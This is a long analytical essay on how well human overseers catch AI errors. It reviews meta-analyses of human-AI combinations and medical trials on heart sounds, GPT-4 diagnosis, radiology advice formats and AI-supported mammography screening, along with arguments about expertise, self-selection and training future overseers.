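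Wei notes that somebody can do part of this work in advance, such as by writing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases. If a programmer writes good tests for the payroll script, every clerk can easily check later versions. So the first premise does not require an expert to be present for every check, although it may require an expert to write the tests.

People also accept many claims without checking them. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) notes that even scientists can't test everything they rely on, so they judge a claim by where it comes from and who made it. Readers can't judge a chatbot's answer this way unless it leads to a source they have reason to trust. Experts have the same problem outside their own narrow field.

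### Whether the keenest users are the worst judges

The second premise can be put in terms of time. Someone who uses AI without checking its answer saves the time the task would have taken, minus the time it takes to get the answer. Someone who checks the answer properly saves less, by however long the check takes. AI therefore always looks better to people who skip the check, and the difference is largest where checking is slow.

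Suppose a teacher can write a lesson plan in 60 minutes, or generate one with AI in 5 and check it in 55. A teacher who checks the plan saves no time, while one who skips the check saves 55 minutes, so we should expect the careless teacher to be more enthusiastic about AI. Now suppose a programmer can write a payroll script in 120 minutes, or generate one in 5 and test it in 15. A programmer who tests the script saves 100 minutes and one who doesn't saves 115, so both have good reason to use AI. Greene's premise is plausible for lesson plans and legal arguments, but much less so for payroll scripts.

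*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), about scientists who hand much of their research to AI agents, explains why *v* is often large. A person who writes code understands it by the time she finishes, but a reviewer has to reconstruct that understanding separately. The paper predicts that most errors will get in through plausible output that a tired researcher skims, because spectacular failures are easy to spot.

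But *v* also depends on who is checking. A lawyer who knows the leading cases might check the contract answer in ten minutes, so she has more to gain from AI than the office worker who would need days. Greene's own post also includes a capable checker, a self-described power user in coding whose team breaks each project into chunks and runs each chunk through tests that a human coder designs or takes part in. This is still faster than working without AI. He is keen and seems well qualified.

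One study suggests that eagerness can be a poor guide to competence. *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* drew on mid-2023 interviews with 78 junior consultants who had just used GPT-4 in an experiment. The researchers asked how they would deal with their managers' concerns about the tool's risks. According to VentureBeat, the juniors' suggestions contradicted what experts in the technology recommended at the time. MIT Sloan describes the juniors as eager to help but unreliable as a source of expertise. The study didn't compare keen people with reluctant ones, so it doesn't show that keen people judge AI worse. Surveys of who adopts AI are better evidence on that.

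The critics could rely on a weaker premise, that wanting to use a tool is no evidence of being able to supervise it. If people supervise AI because they chose to adopt it, then their competence is a matter of chance. This conclusion is less insulting than Greene's and much easier to defend, but still worrying for a hospital or a court.

### The case for broad adoption

The people least able to judge an AI's answer may also have the most to gain from it. The University of Sussex's *AI as a Legal Advisor* reports that cuts in 2012 reduced the share of people eligible for civil legal aid from four in five to one in four, and describes it as unsurprising that many now ask AI instead. Without AI, these people would often get no advice.

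Suppose someone with a legal problem would choose the right course 40 per cent of the time unaided, an AI 75 per cent, and a lawyer 95 per cent. Following the AI blindly would raise the person's accuracy by 35 percentage points and lower the lawyer's by 20. By this measure, the worse supervisor benefits more, even though she never catches an error. One can therefore fully accept the first premise and still want everyone to have the tool.

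The calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are no worse than her own. This can be false if the AI persuades her to bring a hopeless lawsuit when she would otherwise have done nothing. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. A tenant who misreads his own lease mostly harms himself, whereas a hiring manager who trusts a bad ranking harms the applicants, who did not choose to take the risk. A user with access to both kinds of advice may also choose badly. Researchers report in Stuff that people without legal training were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know which was which.

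Economic theory gives some support to the idea that novices gain most from AI. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) summarises his earlier work with Talamàs, in which non-autonomous AI disproportionately benefits the least knowledgeable people and autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. If that is right, the argument for broad adoption is stronger for chatbots that answer questions than for agents that act on their own.

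Autor complains that "guilds of highly educated experts" monopolise medicine, law and higher education. He cites estimates that US healthcare prices rose by around 200 per cent relative to household incomes over four decades, and education prices by around 600 per cent. Nurse practitioners in America now diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do, and their numbers nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022. Autor thinks AI could help many more workers take on such decisions. A medical association that says only doctors can check diagnostic AI may therefore be protecting its members' incomes, but it may also be right. Researchers could find out by testing whether nurses catch as many errors as doctors do.

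Autor wants AI to support workers who already have "foundational training", not just anyone. Nurse practitioners, for example, need a master's degree on top of their nursing qualification. He compares AI to a pneumatic nail gun, which saves a roofer time but may impale a home hobbyist. He argues for moving the line between experts and others, but his argument gives little support to use by people with no training at all.

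#### Learning by use and local knowledge

Rousse and Scapini describe Maya (a pseudonym), an accountant at a restaurant chain whose managers gave her three months to build a live revenue dashboard. She had never used the software and could not program. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code, and nothing worked. She did better once she asked it to explain the steps and compared every result with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed when the AI returned figures for the whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for. An outside programmer who didn't know the restaurants' usual takings might have missed the error.

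Maya is a good example of a self-selected operator who became competent, but she had unusual advantages. She had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting and records she could trust, and a controller in Mexico City whom she met through a WhatsApp group showed her how he structured his data. The case also comes from a client engagement that one of the authors led, and Scapini works at an AI company, so they had reason to pick a success. Maya learned by using the AI because she could find out when it was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice every week gets little such feedback and may only grow more confident.

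### Whether experts are qualified

Some people think domain experts are unfit too, unless they know how AI fails. In the opinion post *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output*, Sutter argues that a senior researcher learns to spot bad work by reading junior colleagues' drafts. A beginner who misunderstands a paper tends to reveal it through an odd citation or a claim that doesn't fit the method. But an AI can invent a citation with a real-sounding journal, plausible authors and a fitting date. The researcher feels as confident as she would with a competent junior's draft, but her confidence comes from experience with different errors.

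Sutter says the missing skill is verification. He wants reviewers to know which parts of an output they checked and which they accepted because they sounded right, and to know when they have checked enough. A partner at KPMG in India, whose firm sells advice on the subject, similarly argues in Business Today that domain expertise is necessary but not sufficient, and wants organisations to test reviewers on how the system is likely to fail. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study of junior consultants, told Warwick Business School that senior professionals need proper training and cannot just follow their juniors' lead.

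This seems right but limited. Sutter also claims that experts without practice in verification will approve AI output more often than novices who have to check everything. But these groups differ in both expertise and whether they have to check, so the novices might do better only because someone makes them check. He cites a study in which a mammography tool's wrong answers misled radiologists at every level of experience. This shows that experts can be misled, but not that they are more easily misled than beginners.

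AI literacy may also be harder to teach than its advocates suppose. Scientific American reports on a Boston University study in which researchers warned students about ChatGPT's inaccurate summaries of academic sources and its trouble with complex maths. Students given the warning about summaries checked them significantly more often, but the warning had no significant effect on the maths problems. If knowledge of AI errors transfers this poorly, reviewers may need training on each tool and task, and retraining when the tool changes.

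### The four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer needs more than the knowledge that expertise and AI literacy provide. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How a radiologist could lack it |
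|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The hospital acts on the tool's alerts even when she rejects them |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and about what would reduce it | She has no idea that the tool misses bleeds on the new scanner |
| Self-control | She can choose any available action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the job | She is in the tenth hour of a night shift |
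| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | The hospital pays her by the scan, and she wants to finish |

How fully an overseer must meet each condition depends on the setting. A factory worker beside a robot may need only a stop button and the judgment to use it. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, the operator in a moral crumple zone is not responsible for the failure. People seem to judge themselves similarly. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

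Competence is not on the list because it overlaps with the conditions already there. A competent person knows what to do and can do it, which helps with epistemic access, self-control, and using causal power well.

A credential such as a medical licence is mainly evidence of domain expertise, which Sterz and colleagues expect to improve epistemic access and sometimes causal power. They do not list it as helping with self-control or intentions. Training for the oversight role itself could help with all four, for example by showing the overseer real system errors and teaching her to notice when her attention slips. The duties that come with a licence, and the threat of losing it, might keep her conscientious. But accountability can also lead her to accept a result she believes is wrong, for example if she has to write a report each time she overrides the tool and doubts she could justify her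 decision.

Credentials may make the fourth condition harder to meet. Hallsworth imagines a doctor or lawyer who has to supervise an AI that has taken over the interesting parts of the job. Out of boredom or resentment, that person might start rejecting correct outputs. He also cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, which linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12 per cent more mental fatigue. Fatigue threatens self-control, even in people with diplomas. Employers can help by making the job bearable. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers cannot stop someone with bad intentions, but a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

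The junior doctor who shows scans to a chatbot may instead lack epistemic access. He has plenty of causal power, since he can ignore the answer, and nobody is rushing him through hundreds of approvals. As both operator and overseer, he may also have a conflict between roles, which Sterz and colleagues illustrate with a personnel manager who has to find the best candidates and also check the hiring tool for unfairness. A course on how chatbots fail might help the doctor, but it would not help a radiologist whose hospital ignores her.

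### Where future overseers will come from

Greene himself raises a problem with reserving AI for experts. If AI does the entry-level work while an expert watches, it is unclear who will become the next expert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". Each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors, but together the firms reduce the supply of people who can check AI output just as the need for them grows.

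The argument relies on how firms recover the cost of training juniors. Luis Rayo, an economist who studies apprenticeship, explains in Kellogg Insight (2026) that a master trains an apprentice in return for a period of work at less than its full value. Firms need a bargain like this because a rival can hire the apprentice away once she is trained. *The AI Becker problem*, in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If an AI can review the contracts, clients will presumably refuse to pay that much, and the firm will lose the revenue that made it worthwhile to train her.

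This doesn't have to end the bargain. *Training in the Age of AI* models it by dividing the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, careers remain at least as profitable as before AI. Suppose a trained lawyer produces $300,000 of work a year and a novice who barely beats the AI produces $100,000. The ratio is 3, and training survives. If the AI improves until the novice who barely beats it produces $150,000, and the lawyer's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2. Below the threshold, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career collapse. But if AI also makes the trained lawyer much more productive, the ratio may stay high.

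Ide shows that the damage can occur even if firms hire as many juniors as before. In his model, novices acquire tacit knowledge, which people cannot write down, by working alongside experts. If automation cuts the number of juniors a leading lawyer needs from four to two, the other two find jobs with weaker lawyers, learn less, and later have less to teach. But if automation saves her so much supervision time that she can run three cases at once with two juniors on each, she trains six people instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first outcome better, though direct evidence on where displaced juniors go is scarce. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns of a collapse of apprenticeship in software, but acknowledges that the labour-market findings it cites do not isolate junior software jobs.

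How much oversight depends on training juniors varies by task. The payroll clerk can test her script whether or not anyone trains junior programmers, as long as somebody can still write the harder tests. But for the contract question, only someone who can do the legal research will find the case the AI left out, and juniors have traditionally learned legal research by doing it.

Brookings proposes medical residency as a model for other professions, since residents examine patients and propose treatments from the start of their training. Rousse and Scapini want protected jobs for novices, with real but limited assignments, regular human review and shared libraries of AI failures. Both proposals would give juniors practice that no longer pays for itself, so an employer, a profession or a government would have to fund it.

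## Experiments on whether human review improves AI decisions

To find out whether human review improves an AI's decisions, researchers need to test people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments don't test the AI alone, so they can only show whether people do better with AI than without it. Suppose a radiologist gets 70 scans in 100 right alone and 80 with an AI tool, while the tool alone gets 90. The tool has made her more accurate, but a hospital that gives her the final say gets ten fewer correct results than it would from the tool alone.

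### The average result

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because some experiments measured accuracy and others quality, they converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

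On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39 lower). AI helped people, but letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better still on average. The loss may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023, although a real loss is harder to detect in fewer studies.

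People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
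| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks. With the hotel reviews, there were 31 errors after human review, so people must have changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. With the birds, only 10 errors remained, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, and it would be a problem for many real uses of oversight because, as Bainbridge observed of industrial plants, companies tend to install the computer because it does the job better than the person who has to check it.

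There is still a case for combining people and AI. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test, because an organisation would have to know in advance which one is better. If a website wrongly assumed that people were better at spotting fake reviews and left the job to them, its accuracy would be 18 percentage points lower than with the AI alone. If it used both, its accuracy would be only 4 points lower. Combining the two may be a reasonable precaution for an organisation that has not tested either, though testing them would be better.

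The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did better (*g* = 0.19), but this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. About 85 per cent of the results came from decisions, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input, so the review is mostly evidence about humans in the loop. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, too few to show whether that works better.

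These experiments used tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Workplaces may differ in both respects. The review measured only performance, so it has no bearing on whether an applicant deserves a person who can explain a refusal.

### The same question for generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classifies or predicts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, and people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight experiments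 with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20.

The loss evidently occurs with newer AI too, and it could be larger now. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so the models people use today are probably stronger than the ones tested. If people add least when the AI performs better than they do, they would add less to the decisions of stronger models.

Human-AI combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 review. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory because they tested many factors one at a time and the experiments also differed in other ways.

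AI agents did nearly all the work of this review, including searching for studies, deciding which ones qualified and copying out the numbers. The human authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked a further 30. That agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but the true rate could still be almost one paper in ten. The authors call their checks a sanity check and want larger, independent ones. Agreement with the 2024 review, which people did by hand, is perhaps the best reason to believe the main result.

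### Doctors with an AI that stops working

These averages show little about what happens when a reliable AI starts to fail, which is when an overseer matters most. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each recording. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 of them (37.5 per cent) were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the results, though 11 experienced doctors are too few to settle whether it matters.

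The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was correct on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal, and the researchers had piloted them to make the blocks about equally difficult. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

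The participants' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last.

In the first block they did worse than the AI, which would have scored 90 per cent alone. The earlier formula for the effect of review, *e·d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*, shows roughly what went wrong. The AI's error rate *e* was 0.1 and accuracy fell by about 8.5 points, so

0.1*d* − 0.9*f* = −0.085.

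The participants must have rejected about 21 per cent of the AI's correct recommendations if they always caught its single error (*d* = 1), or about 9 per cent if they never caught it (*d* = 0). On average, each person therefore rejected roughly one to two of the nine correct recommendations. Rejecting one was enough to cancel the benefit of catching the error.

In the middle blocks, the participants did better than the AI, so they were correcting some of its errors, but they did worse than they would have without it. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so their accuracy was the share of recommendations they rejected. They scored 58.3 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

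After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5 per cent reported noticing a decline.

One reason may be that a reviewer can see when she disagrees with the AI, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose a doctor classifies 80 per cent of heart sounds correctly by herself, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with an AI that is 90 per cent accurate on about 26 recordings in 100, and with one that is 60 per cent accurate on about 44. In a block of ten recordings, that averages 2.6 disagreements with the better AI and 4.4 with the worse one, a difference that could easily be chance. In 1,000 recordings, the averages are 260 and 440, a difference that a hospital logging disagreements could hardly miss. Schlicker and colleagues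 suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of spotting malfunctions, because they can monitor many more cases than one doctor sees.

This doesn't explain the last block, in which the same doctor would disagree with the AI about eight times in ten. Here the participants seem to have doubted themselves. Their trust in the system fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in their own answers also fell, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have led people to question their own hearing rather than the system.

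### Whether answering first helps

*Cognitive forcing* makes reviewers form a judgment before they see the AI's answer. It is an obvious remedy for anchoring, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. Half of their participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

Cognitive forcing brought no overall benefit. In the last block, where it should have helped most, people who had answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for those who had seen the recommendation first.

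People abandoned correct answers they had already given, which is more worrying than the averages. Their first answers, given without AI, were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so they could still hear the murmurs. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so everyone whose first answer was right then saw a different answer from the AI. The group's final accuracy was lower than its unassisted accuracy, so some of them must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

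With 24 people in each group, the study is too small to show that cognitive forcing doesn't work. Schlicker and colleagues want tests in more realistic settings, and they cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues also note that making doctors answer first may preserve their diagnostic skill, though it takes some extra time.

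A hospital could also record the first answers to measure how often its doctors disagree with the AI before it has influenced them. If disagreement rises suddenly across the whole department, someone should investigate, even if every doctor then accepts the AI's result. Cognitive forcing could therefore help the hospital detect a failure even though it does not help the individual doctor resist it.

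### Why experiments contain so many errors

Participants in the heart-sound experiment received wrong recommendations for 20 of 40 recordings. No hospital would knowingly use such an inaccurate tool, but experimenters have a practical reason for making errors so common. If an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, someone who reviews 40 cases will see less than one error on average. They would have to review about 500 cases to see ten errors, and few doctors will volunteer to review that many.

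An experiment in which both groups face the same AI errors can compare two procedures fairly. It can also show how people fail, for example by giving up correct answers. Because Schlicker and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves, their findings will not go out of date when a better model appears.

The experiment cannot show what share of errors a reviewer will catch at work. It may overstate that share, because people who keep running into errors may stay more alert than people who see one a month. Real doctors are also often tired and short of time. But the experiment may understate the share because participants could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which might help a real doctor catch a mistake. Nobody can tell from the experiment alone which influence is strongest.

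A more basic problem is that the same reviewer can improve the decisions of an AI that errs often and worsen those of a more accurate one, as in the earlier worked example. An experiment that uses an error-prone AI may therefore find that review raises accuracy, even though the same reviewers would lower the accuracy of the better AI that a hospital buys. Experimenters can avoid this by separately reporting the share of AI errors that reviewers correct and the share of correct outputs they wrongly override. Others can then use their own AI's error rate to estimate whether review would help.

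### Doctors and GPT-4

A trial from late 2023 became a standard example of people failing to benefit from AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, through ChatGPT, as well as their usual references, while the other half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possibility, and the proposed next steps.

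The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Goh and colleagues had usable transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4, and all 22 had used it, so the doctors do not seem to have ignored the model. The researchers refined their own prompt over several attempts before testing the model alone, so doctors who typed in their own questions may have received worse answers than the ones that scored 92 per cent. The researchers thought training in prompting might help, or prompts built into the hospital's software.

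The researchers also warned against using the result to justify diagnosis by AI without physicians. Interviewing patients and deciding which facts matter are large parts of diagnosis, but the trial did not test them because clinicians had already chosen the cases and summarised the relevant facts.

Later trials found that AI does help doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on patient care decisions, which often have no clear right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3 per cent of consultations without AI and 74.6 per cent with it, after statistical adjustment. The 2023 trial is therefore a poor basis for saying that AI cannot improve diagnosis. It remains a useful warning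 that a doctor with a strong model may do much worse than the model alone, and gains over unaided doctors do not rule that out.

#### How the AI presents its advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms.

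| Form of advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first on the list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

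Radiologists who received a list of five possible diagnoses followed the first entry most of the time when it was wrong. This is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. The radiologists may have trusted the list because it looked as though somebody had already weighed the alternatives.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than it appears in the table, because GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned in steps. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit after adjusting for this, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong. Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore have come from better answers rather than better explanations.

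These radiologists had to write down a diagnosis, so they could correctly distrust the AI and still name the wrong disease. The heart-sound study had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation was automatically right. When there are more than two options, the share of errors that reviewers correct can be lower than the share they notice.

### When people use good advice too little

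Other experiments have found people giving too little weight to AI output, although critics of human oversight tend to worry about people who accept whatever the AI produces. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring of Purdue University about two of these experiments, both of which used classification AI rather than generative AI.

In one experiment, more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. The tool alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but using it did not change their average accuracy. Their assessments moved towards the tool's, but they became more accurate when its predictions were confident and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

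In the other experiment, fact-checkers saw the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone. Some overrode it even when its estimate was 95 per cent.

Moehring compares these judgments with Bayesian updating, the mathematically correct way to combine pieces of evidence. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks into it. The AI gives it a 95 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 19 to 1. The fact-checker has separate evidence slightly against it, which alone would justify 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 38 to 3, or about 93 per cent, so she should accept the statement.

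She might be overconfident and treat her own evidence as if it justified 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by the AI's 19 to 1 gives even odds, or 50 per cent. Or she might judge her own evidence correctly but treat the AI's 95 per cent as if it were only 60, which also leaves her at 50 per cent. Moehring calls this "AI neglect", and found mostly overconfidence among the fact-checkers and almost entirely AI neglect among the radiologists. An employer would see the same unnecessary overrides in both cases, but an overconfident reviewer needs to see her own record of mistakes, while one who neglects the AI needs to see how often it is right.

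The radiologists also counted some evidence twice. Their estimates and the AI's were based on the same X-ray, so much of the information in the AI's estimate was not new to them. If the radiologist and the AI each put the chance of pneumonia at 70 per cent because of the same shadow, the correct combined estimate is still about 70 per cent. Treating the two estimates as independent raises it to about 84 per cent. This mistake can make an uncertain AI prediction worse than none, because the radiologist becomes more confident without learning anything new.

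Together with the heart-sound study, these results suggest that teaching people to be more sceptical may not always improve oversight. More scepticism would have helped in the last block of heart sounds, when the AI was always wrong, but hurt in the first, when people were already rejecting too many correct recommendations. Reviewers need some way to tell these situations apart.

Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, or building AI that focuses on information people don't already use. His results also suggest a simpler solution, in which the AI handles the cases where it is confident and reliable and people handle the rest.

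### Removing one of two human readings

The strongest test of such a division of work is MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram independently. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

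Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in The Lancet. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a woman has had a clear result and before her next screening. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed. The counts below come from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*, and the rates from a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

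| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent less reading. Most images received half the usual human review, yet the radiologists found more cancers and recalled hardly any more healthy women.

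The trial showed, as it aimed to, that the AI arrangement was not worse than double reading by more than an acceptable margin. This is the result that matters for whether a second human reading is always necessary. The trial doesn't establish that AI cut interval cancers by 12 per cent, the figure news reports emphasised, because the confidence interval that Sánchez gives runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more.

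The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within the two years of follow-up. Some were probably dangerous tumours that radiologists caught early. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to harm the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers in the AI group were less often invasive or large, which is hopeful but does not prove that fewer women will die.

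The MASAI trial shows that one radiologist plus AI can replace two radiologists for most women in Sweden's screening programme. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and no group was screened by AI alone, so the trial cannot show what the radiologist contributed. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", though it may justify using AI to relieve them. Clinics with less experienced radiologists should be especially careful, because only one radiologist reads most mammograms under this arrangement.

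Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, with no specialist checking the images at the clinic. The software detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease, enough to meet targets set in advance for the American regulator. The trial did not test whether a human reader would have improved these results. To find out, researchers would have to add a reader for half the patients and count the errors in both groups.

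## Experiments on whether expertise or training makes a better overseer

Experience usually helps people resist an AI's mistakes, but how much it helps varies widely between experiments. In the best-known one, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The ratings appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

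| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only when its AI was right would not have known which of them could catch the AI's errors.

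All three groups also misrated almost a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was correct. The suggestions alone were right for 70 per cent of the last 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would have been right about 71 per cent of the time (0.7 × 82.3 + 0.3 × 45.5), roughly matching the AI, and the inexperienced ones about 62 per cent. Both groups would have lowered the accuracy of a much better AI. However, some of their wrong ratings may have been only one category off, which matters less than a missed cancer.

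Sánchez warns that these figures do not transfer directly to clinics, because the AI erred far more often than a real one would and no patient was at risk. They may also exaggerate the AI's influence, since a radiologist who gives a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment that could check for this, because the software made suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not. Misleading symptoms can evidently fool a doctor and an AI separately. The study had only 13 doctors, so the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

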